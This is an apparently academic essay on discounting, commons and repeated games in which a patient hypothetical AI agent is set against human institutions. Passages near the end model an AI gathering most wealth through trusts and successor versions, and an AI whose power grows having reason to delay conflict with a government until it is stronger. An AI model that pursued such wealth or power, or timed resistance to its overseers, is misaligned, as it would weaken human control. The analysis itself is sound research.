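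The members would also disagree about who should get the fish. The plan that looks best at the start gives the institution more fish early on and, in return, gives the AI agent 82% of the catch in year 50. By then the institution has had its early fish and would rather renegotiate for half. Breton and Keoula therefore consider only sharing rules that the group will still want to follow later. In the two-player example, such a rule keeps the shares constant and gives up the gains from trading early catches for later ones.

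A single country can have the same problem. *Equilibrium resource management with altruistic overlapping generations* considers people who care about future generations but discount those generations' welfare at a different rate from their own. Their overall discount rate changes over time, so they cannot expect the next generation to carry out their plan. An AI agent that gives some weight, but not full weight, to payoffs after its retirement would have a similar problem.

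### Present bias can hold a coalition together

With more than two players, some may sign an agreement while others stay outside and fish freely. A coalition is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the fish war, if a coalition has m identical members and all players choose their catches at the same time, an outsider takes m times as much as each member.

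According to Alderborn and Marín-Solano, Kwon showed that no coalition of more than two players can be stable in this setting if all players have the same constant discount rate. Breton and Keoula found the same limit when the players fall into two groups, one more patient than the other. Adding patient AI agents to a fisheries treaty would therefore not, by itself, allow a larger coalition.

Present bias can allow one. Alderborn and Marín-Solano give every player the same β and derive a condition under which an agreement among all players is stable. If α and δ are both 0.95, it gives these limits:

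| Present-bias factor β | Largest number of players who can sustain a full agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 21 |

Present-biased players fish harder, which makes leaving an agreement more damaging. If one player leaves a full agreement among four, its own first catch rises about 3.6-fold without present bias and 3.4-fold with it (β = 0.5). Its departure reduces the fish left in the sea by 9% without present bias and 15% with it. The leaver shares in that larger loss every season afterwards.

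Present bias may even reduce the total catch. Four unbiased players can sustain a coalition of only two, and all four together take 24% of the stock per season. Four players with present bias (β = 0.5) would take 46% without any cooperation, but their only stable coalition includes all four and takes 18%. If AI agents without present bias replaced present-biased governments in a fishing treaty like this, the full agreement could break down and the total catch could rise.

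This prediction depends on the strong assumptions that the players are identical, have logarithmic benefits, cannot pay each other to join, and can form only one coalition. Stability also varies irregularly with β. In an example with eight players, coalitions of three are stable in two ranges of β but not between them. A coalition is much easier to sustain if it can set its catch before the outsiders do. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.95, a full agreement among six players is then stable however quickly the stock recovers.

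The field evidence that Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite is mixed. One study suggests that present bias among regulators helped cause the collapse of Canadian cod and Peruvian anchovy stocks. Impatient shrimp fishermen in Brazil used more damaging equipment, but impatient fishermen in Zanzibar caught less, perhaps because they had invested less in equipment. None of these studies tests whether present bias stabilises treaties.

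Larger coalitions may also hold together if players anticipate what follows a departure. In the usual definition of stability, a member considering leaving assumes that the others will stay. *Farsightedness in a coalitional Great Fish War* (2010) assumes instead that the member foresees the whole chain of later departures. A member that expects its exit to break up the coalition has much less reason to leave.

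### Threats and private ownership

All the fish-war strategies so far depend only on the current stock, so nobody punishes past overfishing. Cowens and Lewis (1982), in *The Great Fish War*, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let players retaliate. Cave also examines which threats would survive if the players could renegotiate after a violation, since two players who have returned to competitive fishing would both gain by forgiving the violation.

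Suppose the AI agent and the institution agree on equal shares, and either will return to the fish war for good if the other overfishes. By cheating for one season, the institution would gain about a quarter of what it would lose afterwards, while the AI agent would gain well under 1% of what it would lose. Both therefore keep the agreement, even though the institution gains only 4% from equal shares.

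The threat enforces the agreement but does little to determine who gains most from it. The threat can support any division that gives the institution between about 49% and 69% of the catch, almost the same range as a binding contract would allow. The outcome within that range depends on how the two players bargain.

Private ownership changes the outcome more, because a patient owner can keep what it saves. If the AI agent and the institution divide the oil field into separate parts, the agent still extracts 1% a year, but only from its own part, which the institution can't use. With half of the field, the agent ends up with half of the oil instead of a fifth, and after 46 years it extracts more per year than the institution.

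The institution would refuse an equal division because under sharing it can draw on the whole field, and the AI agent drains only 1% a year. With logarithmic benefits, the institution would agree to divide the field only if it got at least 78%. The AI agent would be better off with as little as 2%, because the institution would no longer drain the agent's oil at 4% a year. Giving the institution 80% and the AI agent 20% would therefore benefit both, even though each would end up with the same total amount of oil as under sharing.

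Fish that swim between the two parts of a sea are harder to divide, but a government can sell permanent shares of a fixed total quota. A share that earns 1 a year is worth 100 to the AI agent and 25 to the institution. If the shares are transferable, the AI agent can buy the institution's shares at a price that suits both, and the institution can no longer catch the fish that the AI agent spares.

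## Players who look different distances ahead

The fleets in the fish war differ in patience, but both foresee how each catch will affect every later season. Real players also differ in how far ahead they reason. In a game, a longer planning horizon can harm a player, even though the player can ignore any forecast it does not need, because other players may behave differently towards someone who sees further.

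### A known last round

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs for exactly ten rounds. *Backward induction*, which means reasoning from the last round back to the first, leads them to defect in every round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, note that this is the only equilibrium outcome for any finite number of rounds. Patience doesn't change this, so even two players with a δ of 1 would get 10 points each instead of the 30 they could have had by always cooperating.

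Defecting from round 1 of a ten-round game by backward induction takes ten layers of reasoning. To defect in round 10, a player only has to notice that no round follows. To defect in round 9, it also has to expect its partner to notice this, and each earlier round adds another layer. A player that manages only three layers cooperates for the first seven rounds and then defects.

A player that can do the whole calculation may still cooperate if it doubts that its partner will do the same. Suppose it expects its partner to follow grim trigger at first, and thinks the partner equally likely to start defecting in round 9, in round 10, or never unless provoked. Its expected totals are then:

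| First round in which the player defects | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 |
| Round 8 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 28.7 |
| Round 10 | 28.3 |
| Never, unless provoked | 27.3 |

The player earns the most by cooperating for eight rounds, and defecting from the start would halve its payoff. People's behaviour fits this pattern better than it fits full backward induction. In Dal Bó's four-round games, for example, many people cooperated in the first round and far fewer did in the last.

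Something is *common knowledge* if all players know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a tiny departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. A finitely repeated game then has equilibria close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minmax payoff, much as in the folk theorem. Two AI agents with a ten-round contract might therefore be able to cooperate if each is slightly unsure what the other believes about when it ends.

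Milchtaich and Weiss describe another way cooperation can survive in a game with a last round. If cooperating gradually makes defection less attractive, players who have cooperated for long enough may no longer gain by defecting, even in the last round. The threat to stop cooperating then deters defection in earlier rounds as well.

There is also experimental evidence that people do not look ahead to the end of the game. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) fits a model of limited foresight to people's choices. People tend to repeat their last choice after both players have cooperated or both have defected. When one has cooperated and the other defected, they behave as if choosing at random.

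Backward induction leads to equally odd conclusions in other long games. In the *chain store game*, a chain has branches in many cities, and in each city in turn a local shop decides whether to expand. The chain can tolerate the expansion or fight it, and fighting hurts both. In the last city the chain has no reason to fight, so the shop expands, and the same reasoning applies in every city before it. Most people would expect the chain to fight early on to deter shops in later cities. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, trace this conflict between backward induction and intuition to the way mathematics treats large numbers. They replace the usual number system with one in which a billion is indistinguishable from a billion and one, and find more intuitive subgame-perfect equilibria. Their solution helps little in a ten-round game, where anyone can count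 the rounds.

### Correct forecasts over a short horizon

Philippe Jehiel introduced the *limited-forecast equilibrium* in 1995 for players who cannot foresee the whole game. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) defines it for two players who take turns. Before each move, a player forecasts what will follow each available action, but only for a fixed number of moves. It then chooses the action with the highest discounted payoff over those moves. In equilibrium these forecasts are correct, even for actions the player does not choose. A myopic player has a forecast length of zero, and a fully rational player has an infinite one.

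The forecast covers the player's own later moves as well as its opponent's. Otherwise, a player could keep making plans and abandoning them one move later, as a present-biased player does. Jehiel also shows how players could learn to forecast correctly. They compare several forecasting rules with what happens and occasionally make a random mistake, which reveals what follows an unusual move. As mistakes become very rare, play almost always settles into a limited-forecast equilibrium.

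In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) finds that limited foresight can produce cooperation in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not defection in every round. In the standard theory, by contrast, permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ.

Jehiel (1998), in *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, suggests that players who can forecast only a limited distance ahead may sustain cooperation more easily if they are not too patient. In his model, a player has only a vague idea of what lies beyond its forecast, which makes its choices partly random. A likely explanation is that a more patient player gives more weight to the part of the future it cannot predict.

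### One step too far

An example from Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, shows how looking one period further ahead can hurt. His two players have unlabelled moves, but one can picture them as a supplier that delivers or withholds goods and a buyer that pays in full or underpays. The payoffs per period, with the supplier's first, are these:

| | Buyer pays in full | Buyer underpays |
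|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivers | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Supplier withholds | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The players take turns, and each player's move stays in force until that player moves again. Neither player discounts future payoffs, and the buyer looks one period ahead.

A myopic supplier considers only its current payoff. It delivers after full payment, which earns it 3 rather than 1, and withholds after underpayment, which earns it 2 rather than 1. The buyer foresees that underpaying would earn it 6 rather than 5 for one period and then only 2, so it always pays in full. The supplier earns 3 per period and the buyer earns 5.

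Suppose the supplier now looks one period further ahead. After an underpayment, it expects full payment next time whatever it does. Over the two periods, it would earn 2 + 1 = 3 by withholding and 1 + 3 = 4 by delivering, so it delivers. The buyer can now underpay every other time without losing deliveries. The supplier's average payoff falls from 3 to 2, the buyer's rises from 5 to 5.5, and their joint payoff falls from 8 to 7.5. The buyer does not underpay every time, because after two underpayments in a row the supplier would expect a third and withhold.

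The supplier delivers in every period in both versions. Its foresight changes only how it would respond to underpayment, but its expected response had kept the buyer from underpaying. A farsighted supplier would do better if it could commit in advance to stopping deliveries after an underpayment, for instance with software that stops them automatically.

This kind of loss cannot occur in a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the opponent has perfect foresight. A player with perfect foresight can secure the value of such a game against any opponent, and a shorter-sighted player cannot get more than that against an opponent with perfect foresight. Jehiel notes that this guarantee is narrow, because it applies only when comparing limited foresight with perfect foresight and fails if the opponent is short-sighted too.

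Programs for games such as chess can also do worse when they search deeper, but this happens because their forecasts are poor, whereas the supplier's forecasts are correct. These programs estimate the value of the positions at the edge of their search and work backwards. Around 1980, Nau and Beal found models of games in which searching deeper led to worse decisions. Jehiel explains that working backwards adds errors, which can outweigh the benefit of searching deeper if the estimates do not improve enough with depth.

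### Computing time as impatience

Looking further ahead also takes time. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, reduce a player's payoff slightly for every step its computer takes to choose a move. Suppose both players' payoffs halve every second, but one player's computer performs a million steps a second and the other's performs a trillion. A calculation of ten million steps takes the slower player ten seconds and leaves it about 0.1% of its payoff. The faster player finishes in ten microseconds and loses almost nothing. The faster player's discount rate per step is about a million times lower, so the per-step rate reflects both patience and computing power.

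They apply this to a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because it ignores the work of factoring. With discounting, Bob's payoff shrinks as he works, so he may do better to give up at once and take 1. If his payoff halves every second, trying is worthwhile only if he can finish within about a second, and Alice can choose a number large enough to prevent that.

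Fortnow and Santhanam prove that this works if there is an easy way to generate large numbers that are typically hard to factor. Alice then wins in at least one equilibrium, even if Bob's discount rate per step is any fixed power of hers, such as its square or cube. Bob wins in other equilibria, but Alice moves first and would naturally choose one she wins. If factoring is easy and Bob's advantage is large enough, Bob wins in every equilibrium. These results describe the limit as the discount rates per step approach zero, so they do not give the outcome for any particular pair of machines.

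Patience or speed decides the outcome more directly in a game where each player names a number and whoever names the larger one wins 100. Without discounting, the game has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. With discounting, two similar players can spend so long writing out their numbers that the prize becomes worthless to both. If one player's discount rate is below the square of the other's, there are equilibria in which the more patient player wins. For example, if the rates are one in ten trillion and one in a million per step, writing a number with a billion digits reduces the prize's value by about 0.01% for the patient player and by practically all of it for the impatient player.

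Making a computer much faster extends its planning horizon by only a few moves if it checks every possibility. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, looking one move further takes 30 times as long, so a computer that is a million times faster can see only about four moves further in the same time.

### Foresight in a pollution game

The most detailed comparison of farsighted and myopic players concerns pollution that crosses borders. In the model by Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán, a country that emits E while the stock of pollution is P has a yearly welfare of

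AE − E²/2 − (s/2)P²,

where A determines how much it benefits from emitting and s how much pollution harms it. Natural decay removes a fraction k of the stock each year, so the stock changes at the rate

dP/dt = total emissions − kP.

All countries discount at the rate r. A myopic country, which in this model cannot or will not regulate its industry, emits A whatever the others do, because that maximises AE − E²/2. A farsighted country emits

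E = A − b − cP,

or nothing if this is negative. The term b + cP is the discounted future harm it suffers from one more unit of pollution. With M myopic and N farsighted countries, the Markov-perfect equilibrium has

c = [√((2k + r)² + 4s(2N − 1)) − (2k + r)]/[2(2N − 1)]

b = Ac(M + N)/[k + r + c(2N − 1)].

If one myopic country becomes farsighted, both b and c fall. The other farsighted countries expect less future pollution, so an extra unit now harms them less, and they emit more.

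Take A = 10, k = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the values in one of the paper's numerical examples, and apply the formulas to three countries with a damage parameter s of 0.025 and no pollution at the start. "Country X" is the last to become farsighted:

| | All three myopic | Only X myopic | All three farsighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's initial emissions | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Initial emissions of each other country | 10 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
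| Long-run stock of pollution | 300 | 101 | 84 |
| X's discounted welfare | −3,250 | −196 | −209 |
| Discounted welfare of each other country | −3,250 | −543 | −209 |

All three countries are far better off if all are farsighted than if all are myopic. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán prove this for any number of countries and any initial stock. But once the other two are farsighted, X does better by staying myopic. If X becomes farsighted, it cuts its emissions by about a third and the others raise theirs by more than a fifth. X loses 13 while each of the others gains 334, so they could easily pay X to change.

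With milder damage, X gains from acquiring foresight. At s = 0.01, its welfare rises from −78 to −47. For three countries that start with no pollution, the gain becomes a loss when s exceeds about 0.021. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán put this threshold at only 0.0064 if ten other countries are already farsighted. The threshold also falls if all the countries become more patient, because patient rivals already limit their emissions more and so can increase them more in response to X's foresight.

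The initial pollution stock matters too. With ten farsighted rivals and a stock that starts at its long-run level, the loss begins at 0.0079. Between the two thresholds, a country therefore loses if it becomes farsighted while pollution is low but gains if it waits until pollution is high enough. The paper's introduction links the loss to a large stock, but in its table and simulations the loss occurs when the stock is small. When the gains and losses balance overall, the losses come first, so Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán suggest that a loan could be enough to persuade a country to become farsighted.

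Total emissions can temporarily rise when a myopic country becomes farsighted. Suppose two countries have the same A, k and r and a damage parameter of 0.1. If one is myopic and the other farsighted, the myopic one emits 10 and the farsighted one emits nothing. If both are farsighted, each emits about 5.5 at the start, or 11 in total. Their total falls below 10 once the stock passes about 3.5, and the long-run stock is 29 instead of 100.

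The newly farsighted country still gains despite this early rise. Its welfare improves from about −1,167 to −97 because it avoids so much later damage. The thresholds for a loss apply to cases where the farsighted countries never cut their emissions to zero, so they do not show that foresight hurts at every level of damage.

### Fisheries and groundwater

In the pollution game, a country that becomes farsighted while all the others are myopic always gains. The others emit 10 whatever it does, so they cannot take advantage of its restraint.

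In other settings, myopic players can react to a farsighted player without looking ahead themselves. Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán contrast their result with Sandal and Steinshamn's 2004 fishery model, in which the fleets sell their fish in the same market. If a farsighted fleet catches less, myopic fleets catch more and new fleets may enter. A lone farsighted fleet is therefore not certain to gain.

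Groundwater could work similarly if a higher water table makes pumping cheaper. A farmer who saves water would then lower the neighbours' pumping costs, and they would pump more even if they never thought about next year. Whether a lone farsighted user gains therefore depends on whether its restraint changes what is profitable for the others today.

### When better planning helps its owner

Looking further ahead cannot hurt a player that faces no other players, provided its forecasts are correct and making them uses no resources. It can still make any choice it would have made without the forecasts, and will choose differently only if that is better. The same is true when it faces other players whose strategies stay the same.

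The guarantee fails when other players adjust to a player's foresight. In the three-country example with s at 0.025, X's welfare rises from −196 to −24 if X becomes farsighted in secret and the others keep following the emission rule they use towards a myopic neighbour. If they know about the change and adjust, X's welfare falls to −209 instead. X would find it hard to keep the secret for decades, because the others would notice pollution growing more slowly than they expected.

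Players will often be unsure how far ahead their opponents can see. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models games in which each player has beliefs about how many stages ahead the others can see. *Three steps ahead* studies which degrees of foresight would survive evolution in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length. Each player chooses how far in advance it will learn when the game ends, and may also observe its opponent's choice. If the chance of observing that choice is not too close to 0 or 1, players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead can coexist stably, and they cooperate in the early rounds.

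An AI agent's planning horizon may be easier to observe than a person's if outsiders can run copies of the agent in test games. A company that uses the agent only to forecast the weather or wear on its machinery has no reason to hide how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent also negotiates with suppliers or sets the company's catch in a shared fishery, the company may do better to keep the agent's planning horizon private, or to bind the agent to a simple rule that others can rely on.

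## Patience and the ownership of capital

Restraint can harm a player when its rivals exploit it, but a private saver keeps what it doesn't spend and earns a return on it. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would therefore end up owning all of an economy's capital. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, quote his description of a society split in two, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Ramsey and his successors wrote about households, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference.

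### Why the most patient owner ends up with everything

Suppose households live forever, earn wages and can own capital such as machines and buildings, but cannot borrow. Let i be the yearly return on capital after wear and tear. This return falls as the total stock of capital grows, because each extra machine adds less to output than the one before.

A household with discount rate r gains by postponing some spending if the interest rate i is above r, and by bringing spending forward if i is below r. If a household owns capital and its benefit from spending is logarithmic, its spending grows at the rate i − r.

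Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the conjecture for a steady state, in which nobody's wealth or spending changes. If the AI agent's discount rate is 1% and the institution's is 4%, the return on capital must be 1% in a steady state. At a higher return, the AI agent would keep increasing its spending, so the economy would not be in a steady state. At a lower return, both would run down their capital, and its growing scarcity would push the return back up. When the return is 1%, the institution spends any capital it has, so in a steady state it has none. The AI agent owns all the capital, and the institution lives on its wages.

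Owning all the capital may be less lucrative than it sounds, because the return is so low. Suppose the AI agent and the institution earn equal wages, output is proportional to the cube root of capital, and capital wears out at 5% a year. The AI agent's capital then brings in only about 8% of the economy's net income, and the agent consumes 54% of the total. Compared with an economy of two institutions that each own half the capital, the institution loses its income from capital but earns 22% higher wages because of the AI agent's saving, so it consumes about as much.

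### How the others run out

Mitra and Sorger prove that the economy reaches the steady state in a model where time is continuous and one household is more patient than all the others. Becker's result does not establish this. Their model has a finite number of households, which all foresee future wages and returns correctly but ignore their own effect on them. From some date onwards, only the most patient household owns anything.

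The institution runs out of capital in a finite time because it also earns a wage. Suppose the return is already 1% and the institution owns capital worth ten years' wages. It starts by spending about twice its wage and cuts its spending by 3% a year. After about 24 years, its spending has fallen to its wage and its capital is gone. It doesn't rebuild its savings, because it would have to spend less than its wage for a time in order to spend more later, and an institution whose discount rate exceeds the return prefers spending that falls over time.

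The result is weaker if households make decisions at fixed intervals, such as once a year. Mitra and Sorger report that less patient households must then keep returning to zero capital, but may rebuild some in between. In one example from this literature, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Less patient households fare worse if they can borrow against future wages. Bewley showed in 1982 that they consume nothing after some date, because by then they have promised all their later income to creditors.

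### How long it takes

The speed is easiest to calculate for owners who have no wages, earn the same return and have logarithmic benefits. Each then spends a fraction r of its wealth every year, just as each player in the shared oil field extracts oil at its own discount rate. Its wealth grows at i − r, so the ratio of the AI agent's wealth to the institution's grows at 4% − 1%, or 3% a year, whatever the return. If the AI agent starts with 1% of all wealth, the ratio is 1/99, and the agent reaches half after

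ln(99)/0.03 ≈ 153 years.

It reaches 90% after about 226 years. If it starts with 10% of all wealth, it reaches half after 73 years. Owners with a stronger dislike of uneven spending adjust more slowly. For example, all these times double if doubling their spending cuts the value of an extra pound to a quarter instead of a half.

A percentage point of extra return has the same effect as a percentage point of extra patience:

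| AI agent's return compared with the institution's | Yearly growth of the wealth ratio | Years from 1% of wealth to half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points lower | 0% | Never |
| 1 point lower | 2% | 230 |
| Equal | 3% | 153 |
| 2 points higher | 5% | 92 |
| 10 points higher | 13% | 35 |

An AI agent that was no more patient than the institution but earned a return 10 percentage points higher would hold half the wealth in 46 years. Skill at investing could therefore concentrate wealth much faster than patience, although an investor's advantage usually shrinks as its fund grows and others copy its methods. An AI agent that values nothing after its retirement, and so discounts at 56%, would need a return 52 percentage points above the institution's just to keep its share of wealth.

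### When the impatient keep some capital

A flat tax on returns does not change who owns the capital. Saving falls until the after-tax return is back at 1%, and the institution still spends down its capital. A progressive tax can change the result. If capital earns 5% before tax, and the marginal tax rate is 80% for the AI agent and 20% for the institution, their after-tax returns are 1% and 4%. Each return then matches its owner's discount rate, so both can hold capital indefinitely.

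Newcomers can also prevent capital from becoming completely concentrated. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that new agents keep entering with no capital. The most patient agents may still own everything in the long run, but in one case less patient agents also own some. This seems to happen because patient newcomers have to build up their wealth from nothing, which keeps capital scarce and its return above 1%. If the return exceeds 4%, the institution saves too. With logarithmic benefits, this requires the population to grow by more than 3% a year, because at slower growth a return of 4% would make the patient agents' wealth grow faster than the population.

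Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from complete concentration of capital to shared ownership. A likely explanation is that all three policies raise the return savers receive, which leads less patient people to save too.

Wealth also does not end up with a single owner if patience does not last. In *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998), some agents die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. More patient agents are richer on average, but a patient family's fortune eventually passes to an impatient heir. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) describes a simulation by Krusell and Smith in which each agent's patience varies over time. In that simulation, wealth can become more unequal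 than income without one agent owning everything.

A new version in a line of AI models may spend down the capital it inherits, as an impatient heir would. Suppose successive versions manage the same fund at a discount rate of 1%, until one version places no value on anything after its own retirement. If that version serves for 22 months and spends the fund at a rate of 56% a year, it undoes about 32 years of the fund's gains relative to the institution.

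Owners large enough to affect the return have a further reason to stop saving early. *Strategic saving decisions in the infinite-horizon model* (Sorger, 2008) studies households that take this effect into account. In the example with equal wages, extra capital lowers the return on everything an owner already has but raises its wage. The AI agent owns more capital, so it loses more from the lower return than it gains in wages, while the institution gains more than it loses. If each takes the other's saving as given, the return settles at 2.5%, midway between their discount rates, with the AI agent owning 80% of the capital and the institution 20%.

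Wealth may also affect patience. *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2020) models households that can spend money on becoming more patient, such as through education. Households that start with enough patience and capital keep investing in both and grow richer. The rest stop investing in patience, save less and lose what they have. The split into two classes therefore survives in this model even though patience is not fixed.

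Hayashi also discusses whether the split is fair. If all households start with the same capital, those that end up poor chose to consume more in earlier years, and at the start none would have preferred another's plan. This defence of the split is much weaker for families, because nobody chooses to be born to impatient ancestors. It would be equally weak for the later citizens of a government that had spent its capital.

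### Evidence on patience and wealth

The best evidence comes from Denmark. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) linked an experiment with 3,620 people in their thirties and early forties to official wealth records. Each participant divided ten blocks of money between a payment in 8 weeks and a larger one in 16 weeks, at five different interest rates. The study measured patience by the average share each participant postponed.

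From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same, and the gap between people with the richest and poorest parents was about twice as large. The highest possible patience score was associated with a wealth rank 11.4 percentiles above that of the lowest possible score, or 8.5 after the researchers adjusted for education, income, school grades, parental wealth and other factors.

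Patience alone still accounts for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, so it explains little about any one person's position. It did not predict rank among people with less than a month's income in accessible savings. Epper and colleagues had expected this, because people who have spent what they can and cannot borrow more end up with similar wealth however impatient they are.

The researchers could not assign patience at random, so part of the link between patience and wealth may arise because wealth affects patience or because something else affects both. In a separate survey, 2,548 Danes answered questions about their patience at ages 18 to 21, and their answers predicted their wealth about three decades later. This makes it less likely that wealth alone explains the link.

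In these results, more patient people are wealthier, as Ramsey's mechanism predicts, but the gap is far smaller than the simple calculation implies. If two people without wages had discount rates 10 percentage points apart, the more patient one's wealth would grow about sevenfold relative to the other's in twenty years. In the Danish data, a 10-point difference is associated with a wealth gap of less than 2% of the median. Wages, pensions and limits on borrowing probably explain some of the shortfall. The measured discount rates, which average 39% to 51% a year, are also implausible as rates of spending, because few people use up their savings that fast.

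A similar pattern appears among countries. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses and build up foreign assets. A country with a surplus earns more from abroad than it spends there, just as a patient household in Ramsey's economy spends less than it earns and accumulates claims on the others.

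### What an AI agent would need

An AI agent can benefit from this mechanism only if it keeps what it saves. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a government or developer confiscates all its property. The agent then discounts the future at 4% a year, its original 1% plus the 3% risk, and spends as fast as the institution, so its share of wealth no longer grows. Without this risk, the agent would need 153 years to own half of all wealth. Its chance of avoiding confiscation for that long is about 1%.

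An agent without legal title to property would need a person, company or trust to save on its behalf. Withdrawals from the fund would then determine how much is saved, however patient the agent managing it is. If the owner withdraws 5% a year, the fund grows more slowly than the wealth of an institution that earns the same return and spends 4%, even if the agent would rather spend 1%. An AI agent could come closer to Ramsey's patient household by managing a trust whose rules limited withdrawals and let successive models continue the same policy.

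Patience raises an agent's share of wealth when it has exclusive ownership of its capital, but lowers that share when the capital is held in common. If the AI agent and the institution hold their wealth in separate accounts, the agent's share of the total approaches 100%. In the shared oil field, the agent ended up with only a fifth under the same two discount rates.

Borissov and Pakhnin compare private and public ownership of a nonrenewable resource. Under private ownership, the discount factor of the most patient agents determines the economy's long-run growth rate. If the public owns the resource and votes on how fast to extract it, the growth rate depends on the median discount factor instead. A small group of very patient AI agents could therefore determine long-run growth if the resource were privately owned, but would have little influence as a minority of voters under public ownership.

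The AI agent would come to own most of the wealth only if property rights and limits on withdrawals both lasted for generations. During that time, governments could see its share growing and change the rules before it became powerful enough to resist.

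## When a growing power prefers to postpone conflict

An AI agent that accumulates wealth, or whose abilities improve from one version to the next, becomes more powerful over time. This gives it a reason to put off any conflict with a government until it is more likely to win. The government has a reason to act sooner, while it is still stronger. How strong these reasons are depends on how much each side values the future.

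### Why wars need explaining

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) introduces the *bargaining model of war* with an example in which two sides dispute a prize. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would destroy 20% of it. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the prize (0.5 × 0.8) from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40%, such as an even split.

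Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information and a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, because one side would later break a deal.

Powell (2006) argues that some other supposed causes of war are also commitment problems. Two states that both claim an indivisible piece of land could hold a lottery with the same odds of winning as the war and none of the destruction. They fight because the loser of the lottery might not accept the result.

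The threat of later punishment sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does little to deter attack when one side can eliminate the other. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. However often they expect to meet, the one who is killed cannot punish the other later.

### How patience leads the declining side to attack

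A side starts a *preventive war* to avoid fighting or bargaining from a weaker position later. In Fearon's model, two sides compete for a prize that yields 1 a year. The rising side would win a war with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability p₂ in any later year. Each year the rising side demands a share of the prize, and the declining side either accepts or fights. War reduces the declining side's payoff by c, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever.

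Fighting this year is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining side. If it waits, the rising side will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting next year. Even if the rising side gives up the entire prize this year, waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

Comparing the two values shows that the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning grows from 0.3 to 0.5 and war costs the declining side 5, where 1 is the value of holding the whole prize for a year. At δ = 0.96, the left side of the condition is 0.18 and the right side is 0.008, so the declining side attacks. Fighting is worth 12.5 to it and waiting at most 8.2. At δ = 0.5, its expected winnings from war are worth only 1.4 today, well below the cost of 5, so it gives way.

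The condition needs a correction when the losses from war are very large. If c(1 − δ) exceeds 1 − p₂, the rising side can take the whole prize next year without provoking a war, so waiting is worth at most 1.

Powell instead treats the cost of war as a permanent loss of part of the prize. For each version, the next table gives the highest cost at which the declining side would still attack, given a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 within a year.

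| Declining side | Yearly rate | One-off cost, in years of the whole prize | Permanent loss of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 1% | 69 | 16% |
| Human institution | 4% | 17 | 15% |
| Officeholder who cares only about the present tenure | 29% | 1.2 | 7% |
| AI agent that values nothing after retirement | 56% | Never attacks | Never attacks |

A one-off cost matters less to a more patient player, who compares it with a longer stream of later gains. A permanent loss grows along with those gains, so it hardly matters whether the discount rate is 1% or 4%. Whether a war's damage is better modelled as a one-off cost or a permanent loss depends on what is destroyed, since a factory can be rebuilt in a few years but an ecosystem may never recover.

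The δ in these calculations is the declining side's discount factor. If an AI agent is growing more powerful, whether a government attacks it depends on the government's patience, not the agent's. A government that planned for the next century would have more reason to strike early than one led by officeholders with short horizons. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) quotes a similar judgement by Ripsman and Levy that democratic leaders' short time horizons reduce their incentive to use force now against a future threat.

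As Fearon stresses, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. War can break out without either side misjudging the other. In his model, both know the odds of victory at every date and would like to avoid the losses from fighting.

### How much depends on the terms of peace

Fearon's rising side makes all the demands, so it captures the whole benefit of avoiding war. A rising side that asked for less would be less of a threat. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, derive the condition under which no sequence of divisions can keep the peace, whatever the bargaining procedure. For the same two-stage rise in power, it is

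(δp₂ − p₁)/(1 − δ) > c_D + δc_R,

where c_D and c_R are the costs of war to the declining and the rising side.

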